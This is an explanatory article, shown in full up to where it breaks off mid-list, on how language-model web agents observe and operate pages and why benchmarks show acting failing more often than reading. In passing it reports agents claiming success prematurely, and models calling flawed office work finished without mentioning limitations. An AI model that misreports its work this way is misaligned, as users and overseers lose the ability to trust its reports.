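# How language-model agents operate web pages, and why acting fails more often than reading

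## What a web page is, and how a language model operates one

A web agent is a language model that operates a web browser step by step to carry out a task, such as booking a ticket, changing a delivery address or finding a figure in a statistical database. The model only takes in text or images and writes text. A program around it, called the harness, sends it the page, interprets its reply as an instruction such as "click the Search button", and passes that instruction to the browser. A language model can also read a page without operating it, in which case a tool fetches the page once and the model works from the text. Operating pages has generally been less reliable than reading them, and understanding why requires some knowledge of what a browser does with a page.

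### From HTML to a page that changes

A web server sends a page as HTML, a text format in which tags mark what each piece is: a heading, a link, a text field. Take an invented page that sells train tickets from a single city. Its HTML, much shortened, might read:

```html
<form>
  <label>To <input name="station"></label>
  <label>Passengers <select><option>1</option><option>2</option></select></label>
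  <label>Date <input name="date"></label>
  <button>Search</button>
</form>
<div id="results"></div>
```

The station field suggests names as the user types, so typing "New" brings up Newark, Newbury and Newport. The passenger box is a native dropdown, meaning that the browser supplies it and draws the list of options. Clicking the date field opens a calendar, which the page's own code draws. The results appear a few seconds after the user presses Search, below the bottom edge of the window.

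The browser turns the HTML into a tree of objects, the document object model or DOM, and draws the page from that tree, as MDN's *Document Object Model (DOM)* explains (MDN is Mozilla's reference site for web developers). On the ticket page, the form is one node of the tree. The station field, the dropdown, the date field and the button are nodes beneath it, and the empty box for results is a node beside it. Scripts, which are programs that come with the page and are usually written in JavaScript, can add, change or remove nodes at any time, and the display updates to match. One of MDN's examples is a page whose body contains no headings or paragraphs. When the page loads, a script creates a heading, puts text in it and attaches it to the tree, so the user sees a heading that has no tag in the HTML.

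The suggestion list, the calendar and the train times are all created this way. A program that only fetches the ticket page gets three labels, the numbers in the dropdown, the word "Search" and an empty box, but no fares. The tutorial *DOM Introduction* gives Gmail as an example. Everyone who opens the site receives the same HTML, and scripts then fill in each person's messages. Conversely, HTML may contain text that the browser never displays, such as stored templates that a script will copy later.

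Commercial reading tools have this limit too. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, documentation from the period of its Claude 4.6 models, says that the tool does not support sites rendered by JavaScript. It also says that the tool caches pages, so the text may be older than the live page. Some other fetching tools first open the page in a real browser and let its scripts run, which recovers much of what a plain fetch misses. Even those would find no fares on the ticket page, because the fares are not in the DOM until someone fills in the form and presses Search.

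### Clicks and key presses as events

When a user clicks, the browser finds the element under the pointer and fires an event on it, a signal that something has happened. Developers make a page respond by registering a listener, a function that runs whenever a given kind of event reaches a given element. One physical action can produce several events. javascript.info's *Introduction to browser events* (2022) lists separate events for pressing the mouse button, releasing it and completing the click, and for pressing and releasing a key. Sending a form fires a `submit` event.

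Some events also have a built-in effect. By default, submitting a form sends its contents to the server and loads a new page, but a script can cancel this. MDN's *Introduction to events* gives the example of a form that asks for a first and last name. When the submit event fires, a script checks both fields, and if either is empty, it stops the submission and writes an error message under the form. The same button may therefore load a new page or just add an error message to the current one. Developers can also add and remove listeners while the page is open, so a button's effect can change from one minute to the next, and the only way to tell what a click did is to look at the page afterwards.

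Typing also depends on events. The script behind the station field shows suggestions only after it detects typing. If a program writes "Newbury" straight into the field's value in the DOM, the word appears but no key events fire, and the list of suggestions may never open. *WebFovea* (Han, 2026) describes a web agent that sends real keystrokes for this reason. A script can also fire artificial events, but according to LMU's *JavaScript Events*, a university course page, these are not trusted events. The browser labels them differently from real ones, so a site can detect and ignore them.

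### Four further terms

Alongside the DOM, browsers build a reduced tree, called the accessibility tree, for screen readers, which read pages aloud to blind users. MDN's *Accessibility tree* lists four properties for each entry: a name, a description, a role (button, link, list) and a state, such as whether a box is ticked. The ticket page's button would appear with the role "button" and the name "Search", without its colour, size or position in the layout. web.dev's *The Accessibility Tree* compares the result to a web page of the 1990s, with a few images, many links and perhaps a field and a button. Many web agents use this tree because it is short and consists of text.

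The viewport is the part of the page visible in the browser window. An ordinary screenshot captures only the viewport, while the DOM covers the whole page. So once the train times have loaded, they are in the DOM but don't appear in a screenshot until someone scrolls down.

An iframe is a page embedded within another page, though a user sees one continuous page. Maps, charts and payment forms are often embedded this way from another company's server. MDN's *&lt;iframe&gt; HTML inline frame element* explains that the embedded page has its own document, and so its own DOM. If the two pages come from different sites, a browser rule called the same-origin policy stops scripts on the outer page from accessing most of the inner page's contents.

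Shadow DOM is a part of a page closed off from ordinary queries. Developers use it to package a component, such as a date picker, so that other code on the page cannot break it by accident. MDN's *Using shadow DOM* gives an example with two lines of text, one of them inside a shadow DOM, and a button meant to change both to uppercase. The button changes only the line outside, because the script's search of the DOM doesn't return the other one. A script can still get in by asking the enclosing element for the shadow DOM's contents if the developer has left it "open", but that request returns nothing if it is "closed". Browsers also use shadow DOM for their own components, such as the play and volume buttons of a standard video player. MDN cautions that it is not a strong security measure, since browser extensions, among other things, can get around it.

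### Driving a browser from a program

Programs operated browsers long before language models did, mostly to test websites. Google's *Chrome DevTools Protocol* documents the interface of that name, through which a program and Chrome exchange structured text messages. The program sends commands, and the browser returns results and sends notices of its own. One command returns a screenshot, and others deliver input. In the definition file from Chromium (2017), the open-source project on which Chrome is based, the mouse command takes an action, such as "pressed" or "released", and a horizontal and vertical position in the viewport. A click is a press and a release at the same point. The command does not name a button or link on the page, so whatever is at that point receives the click. Keys work similarly, with one message for down and one for up, and a separate command inserts text without any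 key presses. Input sent this way goes through the browser's normal handling, and the page receives it as trusted events.

With libraries such as Microsoft's Playwright, the programmer names an element instead of working with its position, and the library finds it. According to Playwright's *Auto-waiting*, the library then clicks only when the element is visible, still, uncovered and able to accept input. *Position* (Jiang, Xi and colleagues, 2026) includes a short Playwright program that looks up a route on Google Maps. The program types the starting point and presses Enter, does the same for the destination, clicks the "Driving" button, waits two seconds and copies the travel time and distance. It finds the travel time by looking for an element with the internal label "Fk3sm", so it would return no time if Google changed that label.

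A programmer wrote those steps in advance for one site. A web agent uses the same machinery, but a language model chooses each step as it goes, so in principle the agent can work on sites that nobody has prepared for it.

### One step of an agent

Most web agents follow a cycle, as Jiang and colleagues describe it. The agent observes the page, chooses an action, carries it out, observes the new state, and repeats until the task is done. Playwright publishes a worked example for a tool that connects language models to a browser. The task is to add "Buy groceries" to a to-do list.

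1. The harness opens the page and gives the model an observation drawn from the accessibility tree. It contains a heading, "todos", and a text box named "What needs to be done?", which carries the reference e5.
2. The model decides to type. Its reply names the tool for typing, the target e5, the text "Buy groceries" and an instruction to submit.
3. The harness finds the element behind e5, enters the text and submits it.
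4. The harness takes a new observation. The page now also has a list with one entry, a checkbox beside the words "Buy groceries", and a line that reads "1 item left".

The model learns that the action worked only from the last observation. In the second step, it also had to work out which element on the page would let it add the item. Researchers call this grounding. It is trivial on a page with one text box but harder on a page with forty links named "Details".

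Han's agent runs the same cycle on screenshots. At each step the model receives the task, the permitted actions, a written history of its earlier thoughts and actions, the five latest screenshots and sometimes a one-sentence note on what the last action did. It replies with a thought and one action, and specifies a click by its position in the screenshot. Han divides the path between model and page into four stages. The harness must interpret the reply correctly, make the action take effect, report the effect correctly, and give the model the information it needs for the next decision. A failure at any stage can make the step fail even if the model's decision was sound. The division is useful because it separates the model's errors from the harness's, which look similar from outside.

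Suppose the task on the ticket page is to find the cheapest train to Newbury for two people on 14 March. The agent has to type part of the name, pick Newbury from the suggestions, set the passengers to two, open the calendar, pick the day, press Search, wait, scroll down and read the results. That is seven actions, not counting waiting and reading, on a small form where nothing goes wrong. Most of them depend on an earlier action having worked. Real tasks are longer, and Jiang and colleagues say that booking travel or completing a checkout takes tens of interactions, while work that spans several sites takes more than a hundred.

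### How static reading differs

Static reading means fetching a page once and working from its text, without changing anything on it. With Anthropic's tool, the model gives an address, the service retrieves the text, and the model answers from it. The model doesn't have to choose what to click or check whether a click worked. If a fetch fails, the tool returns an error message and can safely try again, because requesting the ticket page ten times doesn't change the railway's records. An agent that presses "Buy" and sees no change can't retry as safely. The click may have missed, or the order may have gone through while the confirmation was slow to load, in which case a second press could buy a second pair of tickets.

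Looking something up can require operating a page as well as reading it. Finding the fare to Newbury, for example, means filling in the whole form, even though it changes nothing at the railway. Han's agent was built for questions like this, whose answers are reached through the menus and filters of public data sites. Agents could avoid the page if every site offered a direct interface for programs. Jiang and colleagues observe that many sites offer one for searching and looking things up, but still require the interactive page for the steps that complete a task, such as choosing a seat or claiming a refund.

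### A short history

Research on software that learns to operate web pages predates today's language models. *World of Bits* (2017), by Tianlin Shi and colleagues, gave agents small web tasks to complete with a keyboard and mouse, using the page's pixels and its DOM as input. In 2021 OpenAI's WebGPT placed a language model in a text-only browser, where it could search, follow links, scroll and quote passages to answer questions, but had no command for filling in a form. Two collections of test tasks appeared in 2023. Mind2Web recorded what people did on real websites and stored snapshots of the pages, while WebArena set up working copies of sites, including a shop and a forum, that agents could alter without harm. In 2024 WebVoyager tested agents on live sites. Companies then turned the research into products. Anthropic released a feature for operating computers in October 2024, OpenAI opened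 its browser agent Operator to subscribers in January 2025, and Google released a Gemini model for the same purpose in October 2025. Han reports that by 2026 the public ranking for WebRetriever, a set of tasks on 800 live websites, listed agents from Anthropic, Google and the Chinese company Moonshot alongside the research systems.

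## How much more often agents fail at acting than at reading

Researchers measure web agents with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring each attempt. Most benchmarks mix tasks where the agent looks something up with tasks where it changes something, and give one score for both. In the few that scored the two separately in 2025, agents completed far more of the look-up tasks. By late 2026, the strongest models had closed most of that gap in at least one setting, familiar office applications. It is harder to say how much of the earlier gap came from acting itself, because tasks where the agent changes something also tend to be longer and involve more logins and blocks.

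### Looking things up and changing things on 452 sites

Web Bench, a 2025 benchmark from Halluminate and Skyvern, has 5,750 tasks on 452 live sites. Halluminate builds practice environments for agents, and Skyvern sells a web agent, which it entered in the comparison. According to Skyvern's *Web Bench*, the companies chose the sites from the thousand busiest in the world, leaving out duplicates, sites behind paywalls and sites with no English version. In a "read" task, the agent navigates a site to find information. In a "write" task, it enters data, logs in, passes a two-factor check or downloads a file. Each agent had up to 50 steps per task, and people checked the results.

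In *The Current State of Browser Agents*, a conference talk by Halluminate's founders, Wu and Marshall (2025) reported that the best agent working alone completed about 80% of the read tasks and that several others came close. On write tasks, performance dropped by "about 50% or more", though they did not specify whether they meant percentage points or half the read score. *rtrvr.ai Achieves 81.39% on Halluminate Web Bench* (2025), an announcement from a rival agent company, puts the best earlier write score at 46.6%, for Skyvern's agent, and reports 88.24% on read tasks and 65.63% on write tasks for the company's own agent. Everyone who published these numbers had a product to promote, but competing products show a gap in the same direction. The best earlier write score was about 33 points below the best earlier read score, and rtrvr.ai's agent scored 23 points lower on write tasks than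 on read tasks.

The makers also ran OpenAI's Operator with a person supervising it. Operator completed about 80% of the read tasks, matching the best unsupervised agent, and its score fell by only about 10% on the write tasks. Most of the write tasks were therefore possible, and a person could supply what the other agents lacked, which might have been better judgement about a form or just a way past a login or a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to tell people from programs).

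On write tasks, Skyvern found both mistakes by the agents and obstacles that better clicking would not have overcome. Agents often declared success too early, for example after pressing "Submit" when the site had responded with a CAPTCHA. They also failed to find the right element, such as the button that closes a pop-up. Some sites identified the browser as a bot and blocked it, and some logins required a code from an email inbox that the agent couldn't open. Several of these difficulties combined on the site Allrecipes, where the agent never managed to submit a recipe. The task involved two login steps and a form that gained new fields as the agent filled it in.

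The two makers disagree about why read tasks failed. Marshall attributed most of those failures to blocked access and other infrastructure problems, whereas Skyvern wrote that agents most often failed because they had trouble navigating pages or extracted the wrong information.

Agents have to operate pages in Web Bench's read tasks as well as its write tasks. One read task involved several searches, filters, a pop-up and a lot of scrolling. The benchmark also counts downloading a file as writing, although it changes nothing on the site. The gap between read and write results measures the difficulty that forms, accounts and submissions add to ordinary navigation, and an unknown share of it comes from sites blocking the agent.

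### Questions that text alone cannot answer

Another benchmark, *BearCubs* (Song, Thai and colleagues, 2025), avoids most of those complications by using only factual questions. It has 111, with short answers to be found on the live web. Text is enough to answer 56 of them. The other 55, called multimodal, require images, video, audio or real-time interaction. One is what colour of circle appears on the music site Patatap when a user presses the C key against a pink background. People who hadn't seen the questions before answered about 85% of each kind correctly, and they generally found the multimodal ones easier.

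| Agent | Text questions | Multimodal questions |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent | 76.8% | 54.5% |
| Operator | 33.9% | 12.7% |
| Anthropic's Computer Use | 19.6% | 9.1% |
| Convergence AI's Proxy | 16.1% | 9.1% |
| OpenAI's Deep Research (cannot operate pages) | 60.7% | 10.9% |

Deep Research scored 10.9% by guessing, more than two agents that could use a mouse and keyboard. On the Patatap question, Anthropic's agent reported that the page did not respond to its key presses.

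Length cannot explain this gap, because the solutions people recorded averaged 5.8 steps for the multimodal questions and 6.5 for the text questions. The questions also don't require an agent to buy or submit anything. But many multimodal questions depend on understanding a video or picture, and an agent can press "play" without trouble and still misunderstand what it sees. The researchers also removed 13 candidate questions, mostly because Deep Research had found the answers in text. This made sense for a test of interaction, but it left a multimodal half in which agents couldn't find the answers in text instead. Because each half has so few questions, the 22-point gap for ChatGPT Agent has a standard error of about nine points, which makes its direction fairly secure but leaves its size uncertain.

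Some acting failures also count against the text half. ChatGPT Agent struggled with online databases that required dragging a slider to see a full table, setting a filter, or choosing from a scrolling dropdown. People could complete those tasks, and the information they reached was ordinary text. Splitting questions by the form of the answer therefore misses part of the difficulty of operating pages.

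### The same tasks with and without a browser

A cleaner experiment keeps the tasks the same and changes only how the agent carries them out. Song, Xu and colleagues (2024) did this in *Beyond Browsing*, using OpenAI's GPT-4o for every agent on WebArena, the 2023 set of working website copies. One agent operated the sites through a browser, working from the accessibility tree. Another had no browser and wrote short Python programs that called the sites' application programming interfaces (APIs), which let software interact with a site directly. A third could do either at each step. The browsing agent completed 14.8% of the tasks, the API agent 29.2% and the hybrid 38.9%.

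One task asked how many commits (saved code changes) a user had made to a project on GitLab, a site for sharing code. The browsing agent logged in, found the project and opened the list of commits. Other people's commits filled the top of the list, so the agent scrolled until it reached its 15-step limit, then answered zero. The API agent fetched the whole list and counted the matching entries with three lines of code.

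The size of the advantage depended on the API. GitLab's had 988 well-documented functions, and the API agent completed 43.9% of tasks there, compared with 12.8% for the browsing agent. On the administration pages of a shop, which had a weaker API, the browsing agent was slightly ahead, at 22.0% to 20.3%. The API for the copy of Reddit at first had only 18 functions and no way to vote on a post. The API agent scored 9.4% there, and 18.9% after the researchers wrote 13 more functions. When they examined 100 tasks from the whole set, they judged half impossible through the API alone. The API agent had solved 33 of the other 50, so its average understates how well it did where a usable API existed.

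Because the model and tasks were the same, the difference must come from the interface and the harness around it, which involve more than clicking. An API returns a complete list in one response, so the agent doesn't have to scroll and piece together what is on each screen. The researchers note that many language models were unfamiliar with accessibility trees. Their browsing agent was also weak for its time. Three stronger browsing agents scored between 26.9% and 36.5% on WebArena, including AWM, which reused workflows from earlier tasks and scored 35.5%. A better browsing harness could therefore have closed the whole average gap between the browser and the API, but not the 31-point gap on GitLab, where AWM scored 35.0%.

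### Reaching the right page and getting the wrong answer

Even when a task is only a look-up, an agent may fail before it reaches the information or after. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *WebRetriever*, designed a benchmark that measures both, with 1,550 tasks on 800 live sites in areas such as finance, healthcare, manufacturing and public services. Agents started on the site itself and could not use a search engine. The tasks fall under three protocols:

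- The first has 1,000 tasks and tests only whether the agent reaches the target page. Six agents averaged 21.1%, according to human judges.
- The second also has 1,000 tasks, 550 of them shared with the first, and gives the agent written instructions for the site. The average was 29.2%.
- The third has 100 tasks and requires the correct answer as well, which may be in text, a document or a chart. The average was 11.8%.

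The tasks differ between protocols, so the averages are not directly comparable. A further experiment on the third protocol's 100 tasks is more informative. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the right page in 43% of them but gave the right answer in only 21%. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 reached the page in 34% and answered correctly in 16%. So both models failed about half the tasks in which they reached the right page, when they only had to find and report what it contained.

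Navigation still caused more failures overall, since Gemini never reached the right page in 57% of the tasks. Some of these failures came from not knowing the site. When Dong and colleagues gave the two models instructions for the first protocol's tasks, the models' success rates rose by about 8 points. Instructions do not make a model more accurate with the mouse, so the gain reflects knowledge of where things are. A lack of that knowledge may also explain some of the remaining failures.

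Reading can also be hard when there are no forms or menus to get through. *HyperBrowseComp* (2026) describes 423 questions in 13 languages whose answers agents must piece together from web pages, videos, scanned documents, maps and other sources. The best system answered 31.68% correctly, and for more than half the questions, none of five models using their built-in search found the answer. On BrowseComp, an older set of difficult research questions, leading models now score above 90%, according to Steel.dev's *Browser Agent Leaderboards*. Reading scores therefore depend heavily on which questions a test includes, and so does any gap between reading and acting.

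### From 61% to above 90% on Online-Mind2Web

Reported scores on Online-Mind2Web, another live-site benchmark, rose steeply between 2025 and 2026, although scores can also change when the test is run or marked differently. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) introduced the benchmark in *An Illusion of Progress?*, with 300 tasks on 136 popular sites. They had people mark the attempts of six agents. Operator succeeded in 61.3% of the tasks, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 in 56.3%, and the other four in between 28% and 31%.

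These results were well below what companies had been reporting. OpenAI's *computer using agent* reports an 87% success rate for the model behind Operator on WebVoyager, the earlier live-site benchmark. To test how much WebVoyager required agents to operate pages, Xue and colleagues wrote a very simple agent that ran a Google search, opened a result and checked whether the answer was there. It solved 51% of a sample of WebVoyager tasks, which suggests that much of the benchmark tested search and static reading. It solved only 22% of a sample from Online-Mind2Web.

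People are slow and expensive as judges, so most later results rely on a language model to mark each attempt. Xue and colleagues developed one such judge, WebJudge, which lists the task's requirements, selects the relevant screenshots, and determines whether the agent met every requirement. Its verdicts matched people's about 85% of the time, but the success rates it reported depended on the model it ran on. People marked 61.3% of Operator's attempts as successful. For the same attempts, WebJudge's figure was 71.8% with GPT-4o and 58.3% with OpenAI's o4-mini. For the open-source agent Browser Use, the success rate was 30.0% when people judged, 40.1% with GPT-4o and 26.0% with o4-mini.

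Judges make different mistakes depending on their evidence. A judge that sees only the last screenshot misses a filter the agent set wrongly several steps earlier. One that relies on the agent's final message may accept a false claim of success. When Dong and colleagues compared judges on their own tasks, agreement with people ranged from 55.5% to 91.2%. Their own judge agreed most. It also examines the requests the browser sent to the site, which contain the search terms and filters the agent actually used.

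The harness can matter as much as the judge. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a Princeton project, ran the benchmark with 12 models and two harnesses, SeeAct and Browser Use. These are some of the scores from the project's results page, *Online Mind2Web*:

| Model | With SeeAct | With Browser Use |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (medium) | 42.3% | 32.0% |
| o3 (medium) | 39.0% | 29.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 28.3% | 38.3% |
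| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36.7% | 40.0% |

Changing the harness raised some models' scores by ten points and lowered others' by as much. Claude 3.7 also did much better in the tests by Xue and colleagues, where it ran in its computer-use mode. GPT-5's score of 42.3% was the highest Princeton recorded before it stopped adding models, so it doesn't show what agents could do in 2026.

In 2026 reported scores passed 90%. *How we built the best browser agent with Auto-Research*, by Müller, the chief executive of the company behind Browser Use, describes how the company reached 97%. A coding agent repeatedly revised the harness, ran the tasks and studied the failures. Its most useful change was to let the model write Python that parses a page's HTML and extracts data. Earlier versions had offered only tools such as clicking and typing. The company also replaced the judge. Müller argues that a judge working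 from screenshots will treat information an agent obtained with code as invented, because it never appeared on the screen.

The objection to the old judge is fair, but it means that the 97% and the 61.3% from 2025 came from different kinds of agent and were judged differently. The company also used its new judge to guide the revisions, which could tune the agent to the judge's blind spots. Müller replies that the process used only part of the data and that scores rose on other datasets too. Other high scores are harder to check. Müller's table lists OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at 93%, and he notes that OpenAI published neither the judge nor the harness. ABP, another agent, scores 86% with Claude Opus 4.6 in his table and 90.53% with the same model in Steel.dev's.

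Lenient judging probably doesn't account for most of the rise, because at least one very high score came from human evaluation. Yutori's *Computer-use leaderboards*, a list kept by another agent company, showed a system called Hark at 97.7% under human evaluation in August 2026. Agents had become much better at these tasks, but the tasks cover only part of what acting involves. Xue and colleagues left out sites that used CAPTCHAs or other strong bot protection. Müller's three sample tasks all end with finding or opening something, such as full-time legal jobs in San Diego County above a certain salary. When Xue and colleagues classified Operator's failures in 2025, 57.7% were errors in filtering and sorting, often a wrong or missing range of prices or dates. Some of those errors could have come from misunderstanding the request rather than from clicking in the wrong place.

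### Office work, where misreading costs more than clicking

The best evidence against a general weakness in acting comes from office software. *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026), by Artificial Analysis, a company that independently evaluates AI models, reports a test of 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. The model received a short brief and some files, which it had to edit and save using only screenshots, clicks and key presses. It had no accessibility tree or text from the page's code, because these applications draw much of their content as an image. A fixed program then checked the saved files item by item and gave partial credit.

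OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Terra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 each scored 98%. Five models, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, lost no points to clicking, typing or saving. The company examined the lost points of seven models and found that misreading the screen caused between 48% and 100% of each model's losses, though the leading models lost few points overall. Two of the 52 tasks required following a drawn line by eye, and they accounted for all of Opus's lost points and more than 80% of Terra's. On the other 50 tasks, Opus scored 100% and Terra 99.6%.

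The company tried to make the tasks harder, for instance by revising them until a model failed, but found no fair version that separated the best models by browser skill. Although the tasks involve changing state and some need precise clicks, agents made almost none of the errors that would suggest acting is their weak point.

Artificial Analysis also repeated the comparison between a browser and code. The top models scored 2 to 3 points higher when they had tools for running programs on the files instead of a browser. In the GPT-4o experiment two years earlier, the API agent scored about 14 points higher than the browsing agent. The tasks differ, so the two gaps don't measure a single trend, but the later gap was small. The browser still cost more, with an Opus attempt averaging $2.90 in the browser and $0.94 with code.

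However, Excel and Word are among the most familiar applications. They keep the same layout from task to task, whereas an agent on the open web may face a checkout page it has never seen. The files were in a folder the agent could open from the start, so the test provides little evidence about how agents handle logins, bot checks or payment pages. It shows that the strongest models can click and type almost without error in a stable environment.

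### What besides acting could produce the gap

Length alone could explain much of the drop on Web Bench. Wu and Marshall report that some write tasks took almost three times as many steps as read tasks. For example, an agent that completes 80% of ten-step read tasks would get each step right about 97.8% of the time, assuming that every step is equally risky and the agent never repairs a mistake. It would then complete 51% of thirty-step tasks, not far above the 46.6% that Skyvern's agent scored on write tasks. But three times the length is the upper end. The agent would complete 64% of twenty-step tasks, which leaves a gap of about 17 points to be explained by harder forms, logins and blocked access.

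Online-Mind2Web supports this interpretation. In 2025, average success was 31.6 points lower on tasks that took a person six to ten steps than on tasks that took up to five, and another 15.4 points lower on longer tasks. The total drop of 47 points is larger than the gap between reading and writing on Web Bench, even though the tasks were mostly of one general kind. Longer tasks also tend to have more conditions to satisfy, so here too the tasks differ in more than the number of steps.

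Blocked access, by contrast, can stop a capable agent completely. Many sites check for bots when a user signs in or enters data. Wu and Marshall observed that a site may let an agent browse freely and then present a CAPTCHA when the agent starts to fill in a form. The highest scores of 2026 come from tests that avoid this problem, either by leaving out protected sites or by using office files. On ClawBench, which tests agents on making purchases and applying for jobs on live platforms, the best score that Steel.dev lists is only 33.3%, for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6.

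State-changing tasks also carry risks that a success rate doesn't measure. During the Web Bench tests, Halluminate's founders kept getting notices of restaurant reservations that agents had made in their names, and had to cancel them. A benchmark counts a booking that never went through and a booking for the wrong evening equally as failures, but someone has to cancel the second. Agents often fail to report such errors. In the office study, models lost at least one point on 400 finished attempts, and in 349 of those they reported the work as done without mentioning any limitation.

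## Turning the page into text or images the model can use

Before every step, the harness has to convert the live page into input the model can use. In the office tests by Artificial Analysis, the model received only a screenshot. Most research agents have instead relied on text from the page's code, and many combine the two. The choice determines what the model can know about the page and can change the length of the input more than fifty-fold.

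### Why an agent needs more than a reader

A tool that extracts text for reading can discard nearly all of a page's markup, because someone reading an article doesn't need to know which parts are buttons. On the train-ticket form, that would leave a few words and numbers but nothing an agent could click.

An agent needs to know about every control on the page, including those without text, such as an icon that opens a calendar. It also needs each control's state and a reference to it, like e5 in the to-do list example. When the model replies, the harness must be able to use that reference to find the same element, even if the page has changed.

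A page's current state is easy to lose when converting it to text. When someone types in a field, the browser stores the text in the live DOM object, while the field's HTML attribute keeps its original value. If an agent types "New" into the station field and the harness then simply saves the page as HTML, the field will look empty.

Enomoto, Obara and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Observation Reduction for Web Agents*, measured which parts of a page agents depend on. They started with successful attempts on WorkArena, a benchmark that uses the business software ServiceNow, and WebLinx, a benchmark of recorded steps from ordinary websites. They removed the pieces of HTML that the model had reported using, checked that the agent now failed, and then found the smallest set of those pieces whose removal still caused failure. On WorkArena, 80% of these sets contained a single piece.

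Visible text mattered most. Deleting all of it would have removed something essential in 30.5% of the 59 WorkArena cases and 59.5% of the 42 WebLinx cases. On WorkArena, deleting every `value` attribute, which holds data such as a field's contents, would have done so in 22.0% of cases, and deleting the tags that mark dropdowns in 13.6%. The samples are small, but they show that a page can be almost complete and still lack a detail the agent needs.

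### One form in three formats

Suppose the agent has typed "New" into the station field, and the list of suggestions has opened on top of the passenger box below it. With the typed text copied in, the HTML might read:

```html
<form>
  <label>To <input name="station" role="combobox"
    aria-expanded="true" value="New"></label>
  <ul role="listbox" style="position:absolute; z-index:20">
    <li role="option">Newark</li>
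    <li role="option">Newbury</li>
    <li role="option">Newport</li>
  </ul>
  <label>Passengers <select>
    <option selected>1</option><option>2</option></select></label>
  <label>Date <input name="date"></label>
  <button>Search</button>
</form>
<div id="results"></div>
```

As an accessibility tree, it would look roughly like this, where a combobox is a field or box with a list of choices attached:

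```
[12] combobox "To" value="New" expanded focused
[13] listbox
  [14] option "Newark"
  [15] option "Newbury"
  [16] option "Newport"
[17] combobox "Passengers" value="1"
  [18] option "1" selected
  [19] option "2"
[20] textbox "Date"
[21] button "Search"
```

A bare numbered list of interactive elements is shorter still:

```
[1] <input> "To"
[2] "Newark"
[3] "Newbury"
[4] "Newport"
[5] <select> "Passengers"
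[6] <input> "Date"
[7] <button> "Search"
```

| Information | HTML | Accessibility tree | Numbered list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names of the controls | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| "New" already typed | Kept | Kept | Lost |
| One passenger selected | Kept | Kept | Lost |
| Suggestions cover the passenger box | In the style code | Lost | Lost |
| Empty box for the results | Kept | Lost | Lost |

A model that works from the list can't tell whether it has already typed anything. The tree shows this, but the model may try to click the passenger box, which the suggestions are covering.

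Real agents lose information in the same way. *Thinking vs. Doing* (2025) shows a rich and a simple version of the same shop administration page. In the rich version, a button named "All Store Views" follows the label "Scope:" and is marked as opening a menu. The simple version keeps only the button and its name. It also omits a link that has no name, so a model given only that version would have no way to detect the link.

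### What each format costs

Models process text in tokens, short pieces that average about four characters in English, and companies usually charge by the token. HTML uses a lot of them. *Building Browser Agents* (Vardanyan, 2025) describes a text field labelled "Total Weight (kg)" that takes up more than 100 lines of HTML, mostly containers and styling, but only two lines in the accessibility tree. Whole pages in WorkArena run from 40,000 to 500,000 tokens, and the survey *Efficient GUI Agents* (2026) cites an agent that encountered pages of up to 800,000.

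*Beyond Pixels* (Schiepanski and Piël, 2025) compared formats on 52 page states from 18 Online-Mind2Web tasks. For each state, GPT-4o had to name the elements to act on next, and the researchers checked its answer against the elements two engineers had marked. The test measures whether the model can find the right elements, not whether it can finish a task.

| What GPT-4o received | Average tokens | Success |
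|---|---|---|
| Raw HTML | 139,780 | 42.3% |
| HTML shortened by their program, D2Snap | 21,130 | 73.1% |
| Markdown with the controls left in | 5,240 | 46.2% |
| Labelled screenshot and a list of the labelled elements | 3,780 | 67.3% |
| That list without the screenshot | 1,460 | 61.5% |
| Plain screenshot | 2,290 | 1.9% |

Raw HTML scored badly mainly because 42% of the pages exceeded GPT-4o's context window, the most text it can take in at once. If those pages all counted as failures, GPT-4o succeeded on about 73% of the pages that fit. That matches its score with the shortened HTML, although the pages that fit were shorter.

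D2Snap merges nested containers, drops the attributes it rates as less useful, and cuts sentences from long passages, but leaves buttons, links and fields intact. The Markdown version also kept these controls but removed the structure around them, and it scored 27 points lower. That gap is too large to be chance in a test of this size, so the surrounding structure seems to help a model tell controls apart. The six-point gaps among the top scores could easily be chance, and the researchers picked their preferred D2Snap setting after seeing the results.

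The 1.9% for plain screenshots reflects how badly GPT-4o estimated positions in an image. Model providers shrink images before the model processes them, which keeps the token count low but blurs small buttons. But GPT-4o is a 2024 model, and the leading models in the office tests clicked accurately from screenshots alone. Screenshots also work where text isn't available. *OS-Omni* (2026), a benchmark that covers desktop, phone and web applications, uses them in its main tests because some applications may not provide clean text data.

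Labelled screenshots let the model choose an element without giving its exact position. The harness finds the clickable elements in the DOM and draws a numbered box around each on the screenshot, and the model answers with a number. This works well with a handful of elements, but Vardanyan found that on a calendar with cells 24 pixels wide, the labels overlap and make the image unreadable. The harness also can't label a control that it fails to find in the DOM.

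Agents make different mistakes with text than with images, which is the main argument for combining the two. *A11y-Compressor* (2026) describes a flight-booking task in which a privacy notice covered the page. Given a screenshot, the agent recognised the notice but clicked in the wrong places until it ran out of steps. Given an accessibility tree, it didn't recognise that the notice was blocking the page and kept trying to use the form behind it.

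### Pruning a page, step by step

Since most of a page is irrelevant to any one step, many harnesses prune the page before the model sees it. The simplest methods follow fixed rules. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) removes a line of text from the accessibility tree when the element above it has the same words in its name, as happens with most buttons. It exempts headings and paragraphs, because applying the rule to them could remove the page's prose. *AgentOccam* (2024) removes redundant text and formatting. *Plan-MCTS* (2026) reuses AgentOccam's method and describes it as dropping every element that has no meaningful text and that a user can't interact with, while keeping the hierarchy of the rest.

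These rules are the same for every task. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Prune4Web*, instead use a language model to choose search terms for each step, without giving it the HTML. Their method works as follows:

1. A planning model receives the task, a screenshot and the earlier actions. It writes a small sub-task, such as "Find the destination field".
2. A program goes through the HTML and keeps the elements whose tag or role marks them as interactive, such as links, buttons and input fields. It attaches useful text from the other elements to the nearest interactive one.
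3. A language model reads the sub-task and writes a list of keywords, each with a weight *w*.
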